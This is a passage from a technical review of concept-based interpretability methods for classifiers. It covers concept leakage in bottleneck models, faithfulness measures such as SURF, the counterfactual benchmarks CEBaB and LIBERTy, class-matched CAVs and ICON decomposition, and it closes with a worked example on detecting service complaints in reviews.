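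Even with the remedy, models with random names were far more accurate than chance, which is 0.5% for 200 species. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to leakage. The detectors may also have found real visual features that the random names don't describe. For example, a detector given the name "bird pizza" might consistently mark round, reddish birds.

This experiment used images, but the mechanism does not depend on them. If a language model proposes concepts for each programming language and the annotator looks for the PHP concepts only in PHP files, every PHP concept becomes a label for PHP. Marmello's "PHP function declaration" set had the same structure. TCAV does not use concept names, so the equivalent test for TCAV is to replace the examples.

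### How concept values leak the label

Leakage means that a predicted concept value contains information about the class beyond what the concept itself provides. If $c$ is the true concept label, $\hat c$ the predicted value and $y$ the class, there is leakage when $\hat c$ still helps to predict $y$ after $c$ is known:

$$I(\hat c\,;\,y \mid c) > 0$$

Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if $\hat c$ adds nothing.

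Consider a constructed bottleneck for film reviews with the single concept "mentions the acting". Half the reviews in each class mention it, so the true label says nothing about sentiment. The model outputs these values:

| Review | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the acting | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Does not mention it | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept prediction is correct for every review, but each of the four numbers also identifies the sentiment. Even a final layer with a single cut-off at 0.8 would classify 75% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% if it were given only the true concept label. Concept accuracy alone does not measure this sentiment information, because 0.9 and 0.7 both round to 1.

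Researchers can measure leakage directly by replacing the predicted concept values with true labels and seeing how much class information disappears. This requires reliable labels for every concept. Without such labels, they can compare real concept names with random ones or limit how many concepts a prediction may use. The limit matters because a large set of concepts can preserve nearly everything in the original activation. For example, a linear layer can almost always recover a 768-dimensional activation exactly from 768 random linear combinations of its values. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which a concept layer about half the size of the activation preserved the original model's accuracy.

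CB-LLM, a text bottleneck in the comparison by Ranjbar and colleagues, could be at risk of leakage. It uses concepts that a language model generates for each class. On AG News, its label purity was 0.82, compared with 0.51 for their own end-to-end model, while the two were almost equally accurate at about 94.5%. High purity doesn't prove leakage, since a concept such as "match result" does belong to sports news. Repeating the annotation with random concept names would show how much of CB-LLM's accuracy depends on what the concepts mean.

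Their toxicity classifier contains a different kind of hidden information. After training, they froze the model and learned a multiplier for each concept value, partly to make predictions less sensitive to swapping one identity term for another. Such a swap then changed the toxicity logit by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45, while the F1 score fell only from 0.708 to 0.698. They did not specify which concepts related to identity. The concept values must therefore have carried information about identity terms, whether or not the concepts' names mentioned identity.

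Leakage can help a user who only wants accurate predictions, because no list of concepts covers everything relevant and a model restricted to the listed ones will make avoidable mistakes. But leakage can make explanations misleading. If "mentions the acting" has a large weight because its value also encodes sentiment, a reader will draw the wrong conclusion about acting. Instead of relying on leakage, some designers add a separate unnamed component to the bottleneck, which restores accuracy and shows how much of the prediction the concepts leave unexplained.

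### Testing the measures with random concepts

Random concepts can also test whether a measure of faithfulness (how well an explanation matches the model's computation) works. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026) starts from the requirement that an explanation with random concepts should score worse than a correct one.

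They study explanations that consist of concept directions and a weight for each direction. Their measure, SURF, adds up the weighted concept values for each class and compares the resulting outputs with the model's own:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P_{i,k}(h)$$

Here $P_{i,k}(h)$ is the value of concept $k$ for class $i$ given the activation $h$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's weight. The comparison covers all classes, so an explanation that reproduces only the winning class can't score well.

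Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two earlier measures on three explanations of an image classifier. The first was perfect because it consisted of the classifier's own final-layer weights. The second had the correct directions but random weights, and the third was entirely random. The table gives the error in the predicted probabilities, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible result).

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random weights | Random directions and weights |
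|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random weights because its calculation does not use weights. ConceptSHAP's measure gave the random explanation a much higher faithfulness score than the perfect one. It trains a network with a million parameters to reconstruct the activation from the concept values, so a good score may reflect what that network learned rather than what a reader can learn from the explanation. In this version of the test, the reconstruction reproduced the classifier's top prediction for 97.6% of images with random concepts, but for 9% with the perfect explanation.

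Kumar and Ahuja also object to measuring faithfulness by deletion. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly. It can also produce activations that no real input would cause, and the model's response to those means little. The same objections apply to ablations in text models, including the projections Garg and colleagues used.

SURF's formula would also work for a text classifier whose last step is linear, since it contains nothing specific to images, but it does not extend to earlier layers, where the relation between concepts and outputs is no longer linear. SURF also cannot detect class separation. The perfect explanation in the test has exactly one direction per class, the one that raises that class's logit. These directions could be named after any concepts, and SURF's error would still be zero.

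## Tests that hold the class fixed or change only the concept

SURF checks whether an explanation reproduces a model's outputs on existing inputs, where a concept and its class may always occur together. To separate the two, analysts can edit a text so that only the concept changes, compare texts of the same class, or audit many concepts at once, including the class label.

### Measuring a concept's effect with edited reviews

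Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a benchmark of counterfactual pairs. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them so that the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, negative or absent. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editing goal.

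Let $x$ be a text, $x'$ its edited version and $f$ the classifier's list of class probabilities. The individual causal concept effect is the change in the prediction:

$$\text{ICaCE}(x, x') = f(x') - f(x)$$

The causal concept effect is the average change in a model's output over many pairs of texts with the same concept change. For a BERT model that predicts star ratings, changing the sentiment about food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. The same change raised it by 1.42 stars for service and 0.75 for noise.

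An explanation method has to estimate the effect without access to the edited text. Abraham and colleagues measure its error in three ways. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the estimated and measured effects, and is 0 when they are the same, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The norm difference compares only the sizes of the effects, and the Euclidean distance reflects differences in both direction and size.

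Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.8 probability of being negative, and 0.3 after an edit changes the waiter from rude to friendly. The measured effect is −0.5 for "negative" and +0.5 for "positive". An explanation that predicts −0.2 and +0.2 has a cosine distance of 0 because the direction is right, but a norm difference of 0.42 because the predicted effect is too small.

The table gives the average errors for the BERT model with five classes. The results are from 2022 and describe small classifiers of that period.

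| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random predictions | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Approximate match | Finds another review with the aspect labels the edited one would have | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Average difference | Subtracts the mean predictions for the two values of the aspect | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the output from all four aspect labels, then changes one | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
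| TCAV | Uses the concept sensitivity for each class | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the prediction among the CAVs | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the language model to forget the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | Repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The approximate match needs no access to the network, yet it had the smallest size error and nearly the best result for direction. Abraham and colleagues conclude that most methods cannot beat this simple baseline.

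The average difference includes the effects of other aspects, because reviews that praise the food often praise the service too. A confounded CAV has the same weakness, since its sensitivity at the layer just below the output is also a difference between two sets' mean outputs.

When the classifier had only two classes, positive and negative, the average difference had a size error of 0.50, almost as large as the 0.52 for random estimates. The S-Learner, which holds the other aspects constant, had an error of 0.30. Part of this improvement may come from the S-Learner adapting its estimate to each review, which the average difference does not do.

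### Why TCAV's direction was no better than random

TCAV's direction error stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 across four networks and three versions of the task. Abraham and colleagues say this needs further analysis, but their set-up may explain it.

Each CAV was trained to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't, so a CAV for "mentions food" does not point from bad food to good food. TCAV's input also doesn't include whether an edit makes the food better or worse. If TCAV gives both texts in a pair the same estimate, and the test uses each pair in both directions, the two cosine distances average exactly 1.

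TCAV probably got effect sizes wrong for a different reason. A derivative along a CAV of unit length has no natural scale, so its size need not match the effect of rewriting a sentence. TCAV's estimates seem to have been close to zero with two classes, where its size error was 0.30 and its Euclidean error was 0.31. When an estimate's direction is unrelated to the true effect, those two errors can be nearly equal only if the estimate is close to zero. Near-zero estimates have low error when most edits barely change the prediction, which could explain why TCAV did relatively well with two classes and worse with five.

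The benchmark therefore shows that this version of TCAV fails to predict the effects of edits, but it provides little evidence about a CAV that contrasts complaints about service with praise. Such a CAV would distinguish negative from positive opinions of service, but it could also reflect class separation, because most complaints come from reviews with low ratings.

### Counterfactuals from a known process

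In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced human editors with a process they specified themselves. Formulas compute concept values, such as a nurse's age, department and seniority, from one another and from random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words from these values, a template and an invented persona.

Creating the counterfactual means changing one concept, recomputing every concept that depends on it, and having GPT-4o generate the text again. The noise, template and persona stay the same, and GPT-4o always chooses the most likely next token, so regenerating the text adds no new randomness.

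The three datasets cover workplace violence against nurses, diagnosis from forum posts, and job applications. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, three fine-tuned and two (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o) used without training. They report the error and order-faithfulness, which is the share of comparisons in which an explanation ranks two concept changes in the same order as their measured effects.

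The best method matched each text with the most similar real text that had the new concept value, judging similarity by the activations of a classifier fine-tuned on the same task. Its average error was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness was 0.74. Its error was lowest, at 0.16, for DeBERTa, the explained model most like the matching classifier. For GPT-4o it was 0.48, not far below the 0.52 to 0.59 of the other methods.

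Toker and colleagues used TCAV's CAVs in ConceptSHAP to rank concepts by overall importance, but did not score TCAV by itself. A random ranking would agree with the true order in half of the comparisons. ConceptSHAP's average agreement was 0.44 for workplace violence, 0.33 for diagnosis and about 0.45 for job applications, while the best matching method averaged roughly 0.8 to 0.9. ConceptSHAP's averages cover only three models, but they provide no evidence that the CAVs helped rank the concepts.

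Asking another language model, Gemini, to rewrite the text did much worse here, with an error of 0.55. Earlier work by Gat and others had found that language-model rewrites gave the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that humans and language models edit in similar ways, so a method can score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. But their own counterfactuals also include changes in other concepts, and an editor who doesn't know the formulas can only guess those changes.

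### What edits leave open

A rewrite may change more than the concept. Abraham and colleagues divided the number of characters changed in each rewrite by the length of the longer text. The results peaked near 0.28 and 0.77, which means that many rewrites replaced most of the review.

In one pair, the text changes from "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" By the majority labels, ambiance changes from negative to absent, but the edit also reverses the verdict on the whole visit, so a classifier that ignored ambiance would still rate the two texts differently. In another pair, "a HOTEL restaurant" becomes "an extremely loud restaurant", which adds a mention of noise but also removes the mention of the hotel.

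Abraham and colleagues checked for two other sources of error. In 176 cases, the dataset has two edits of the same review with the same goal, and their ratings mostly differed by no more than one star. RoBERTa identified which of ten frequent contributors had written a text in 14% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing, so writing style was only a weak clue to who wrote it.

In LIBERTy, changing one concept can also change others by design. One example changes a nurse's gender from male to female, and the formulas then move the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. A classifier that read only the department would still change its prediction, and the benchmark would count this as an effect of gender. The measured effect is a total effect, which includes everything the concept influences. To find out whether the classifier responds to gender itself, an analyst would have to keep the department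 fixed.

Generated text can also omit concept values it was meant to express. Human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in LIBERTy's texts on average, but only 85% in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts more heavily. If a changed value never appears in the text, the measured effect will be too small.

Even a perfect pair only shows that the edit affects the output. It doesn't show that a particular CAV carries the effect. An analyst can test this by moving the original activation towards the edited one, but only along the CAV:

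$$h^* = h(x) + \big[(h(x') - h(x)) \cdot v_C\big]\,v_C$$

If the logit changes almost as much for $h^*$ as for the edited text, the CAV accounts for most of the edit's effect. The class direction could also pass this test, because an edit that makes a review less negative also moves its activation towards the positive class. The test therefore needs either a comparison with a placebo's CAV or a CAV trained against class-matched negatives, which remove the class direction.

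### Comparing texts of the same class

Analysts who want to repair a classifier also need a concept direction that doesn't contain the class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares several repair methods for image classifiers and recommends same-class training. One of the methods, P-ClArC, removes the direction of an unwanted concept from the activations. If that direction also contained the class, the repair would delete information the classifier needs.

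The study also notes that when an unwanted feature occurs almost only in one class, images that break the pattern are so rare that choosing a model on validation data becomes unreliable. Same-class CAVs need class members both with and without the concept, so one of these groups will be scarce in the cases where matching matters most.

Pattern-based CAVs address a different problem, which is that the best linear separator can include features that only help to cancel noise. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, and text length adds the same random amount to both coordinates. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the noise, so the best separator points along (1, −1). The concept only changes the first coordinate, so the pattern-based CAV is (1, 0). If a classifier's logit depends only on the second coordinate and increases with it, the separator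 would suggest that the concept lowers the logit, while the pattern-based CAV gives a sensitivity of zero.

Since a pattern-CAV alone does not remove the class, analysts can combine the two remedies by taking the difference of means within each class $y$ and averaging over the classes, with weights $q(y)$ that add up to 1:

$$v_C = \sum_y q(y)\,(c_y - m_y)$$

Here $c_y$ and $m_y$ are the mean activations of the class's examples with and without the concept. The average of the within-class directions excludes the class differences present in the full CAV, but it may not represent any single concept if those directions differ widely.

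Analysts should match negatives to concept examples by their correct label, not by the classifier's output. Choosing negatives with the same logits as the concept examples forces the sensitivity at the layer just below the output to zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on the concept.

Matching on the correct label can also mislead when the concept helps to determine the label. Suppose restaurant reviews complain about the service, the food, both or neither, all equally often, and any complaint makes a review negative. Half of the negative reviews that complain about service also complain about food, but all the negative reviews that don't complain about service complain about food, because otherwise they would not be negative. A same-class CAV for service complaints therefore also points away from food complaints. A classifier that counts food complaints and ignores service would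 get a score of 0, which looks as if service complaints made a review less negative.

Matching on class creates this problem when the concept helps determine the class. A file does not become PHP because it declares a function, so matching on language does not create the problem. Matching on diagnosis in LIBERTy does not create it either, because the disease determines the symptoms. In reviews, the complaints determine the rating, so analysts who match on rating also have to match on the other complaints.

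### Auditing many concepts together

ICON decomposition, the method of Rane and colleagues, needs a few hundred examples with labels for every concept and for the class. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among them in two steps:

1. A technique called partial least squares finds a weighted mix of concepts and a direction in the layer that vary together as strongly as possible. The method subtracts both and repeats the search on what remains, until new pairs add almost nothing.
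2. For each pair, it takes the concepts in order of their weight in the mix. Each concept gets credit only for variation along the direction that the earlier concepts did not explain.

A concept's importance is the sum of its credits divided by the total variation in the layer. Variation that no concept explains is reported separately.

Rane and colleagues tested this on synthetic images where they knew the true importance of 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the images. They measured error on a scale from 0 for perfect recovery to 1 for complete disagreement. In the two hidden layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure was slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

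Irrelevant concepts caused much of the difference. When their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, their importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 under linear probes and at most 1.2 under ICON. The comparison is somewhat uneven because probe and CAV scores do not measure shares of variation.

The skin-cancer experiments also tested whether ICON detects shortcuts a network has learned. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks on data in which the microscope lens appeared in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. As that percentage grew, the lens's share of the importance in the output rose from about 0% to 43%. The lens's contribution to the networks' accuracy also rose, reaching 7 percentage points.

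The next test used a network that had learned the lens shortcut, and added a timestamp to the audit images so that it often appeared together with the lens. No network had seen timestamps in training. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1% of the importance. The ordinary CAV score varied between 0.5% and 11%, while the pattern-based score stayed at about 9%, which made it more stable but consistently wrong. The error came from another concept, the lens, rather than from the class, but the mechanism is the same.

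A network trained on brain scans distinguished binge drinkers from controls with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON identified the person's sex as the main influence on its output. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is good independent support for ICON's result. All these experiments used images, but ICON needs only activations and labels, which text classifiers also provide.

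### When the class label is one of the concepts

Rane and colleagues recommend entering the class label alongside the concepts, which can greatly reduce a concept's share.

For a single logit, the calculation is simple. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of two variables with the logit, with $r_1$ the stronger, and let $\rho$ be their correlation with each other. The first variable receives $r_1^2$ of the variation, and the second receives

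$$\frac{(r_2 - \rho\, r_1)^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Suppose a sentiment classifier's logit for "negative" has a correlation of 0.9 with the correct label and 0.6 with complaints about service. The label and the complaints also have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. On their own, the complaints explain 36% of the variation in the logit. If the label is accounted for first, it explains 81%, and the complaints add only 0.6 percentage points.

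The small share does not prove that the classifier ignores the complaints, because any overlap between the complaints and the label is attributed to the label. The 36% would be just as misleading, since it includes every other reason why reviews that complain about service are negative. Reporting the results with and without the label shows how much they depend on including it.

The label does not always explain a classifier's output better than a concept does. In the binge-drinking network, the label explained almost nothing once sex was accounted for. The network was often wrong, and its output followed sex more closely than the correct answer. A method like ICON can detect a shortcut most clearly from such errors, because the concept and the label differ in those cases, but a highly accurate classifier makes few of them.

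A method can also attribute a large share of the variation in a classifier's output to the label without showing how the classifier recognises the class. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the output to age and less than 1% to each of the other concepts tested. The network is therefore unlikely to use any of those other concepts as a major shortcut, but the result doesn't show which features of the brain it uses.

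### An illustration: "complains about service"

This invented example applies the tests to two sentiment classifiers and the reviews described above, which contain complaints about service, food, both or neither. Every negative review contains a general verdict, such as "never again". Both classifiers add one point to the "negative" logit if they detect the verdict and another if they detect a complaint about food. Only the first classifier adds a point for a complaint about service.

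The table shows the sensitivity to the unscaled CAV just below the output. This sensitivity is again the difference in mean logit between the two sets.

| Concept set | Negative set | Classifier uses service complaints | Classifier ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about service | Random reviews | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Random negative reviews (placebo) | Random reviews | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Complaints about service | Negative reviews without them | 0.50 | −0.50 |
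| Complaints about service and food | Complaints about food only | 1.00 | 0 |

In the first row, both classifiers have a TCAV score of 1, so the ordinary design cannot distinguish them. The placebo also scores 1 for both. Comparing the sizes of the sensitivities does distinguish them, because the concept's sensitivity is higher than the placebo's for the classifier that uses service complaints and lower for the one that ignores them.

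The third row matches the class but not the complaints about food. It separates the two classifiers, but it gives the second a score of 0 and wrongly suggests that service complaints count against "negative". The fourth row matches both and gives the correct answer.

Held-out classes can test what the direction represents. If the classes are star ratings, the analyst could train the CAV on one- and two-star reviews, then check whether it distinguishes four-star reviews that complain about service from four-star reviews that complain about noise. A direction for service complaints should do this well, whereas one that only separates low ratings from high ones should be right about half the time. Both groups need to contain complaints because otherwise a direction for general negativity could tell them apart.

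Counterfactual pairs test whether the classifier uses the concept. The analyst takes negative reviews that complain about both service and food and removes only the complaint about service. The reviews remain negative, so the correct label doesn't change. The logit falls by one point in the first classifier and stays the same in the second. CEBaB contains 857 pairs in which the verdict on service is negative in one text and absent in the other, but only pairs whose overall rating stays low would suit this test.

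A further edit replaces the complaint about service with an equally harsh one about noise. If the logit stays the same, the classifier may respond to complaints in general. Complaints about service would then still influence the prediction, but "complains about service" would be too narrow a name for what the classifier detects.

The tests can also give conflicting results. If removing the complaint lowers the logit but the matched CAV has no effect, the classifier uses the complaint and the CAV does not capture it. The layer may already have merged the complaint into its overall estimate of sentiment, so the analyst should also test an earlier layer.
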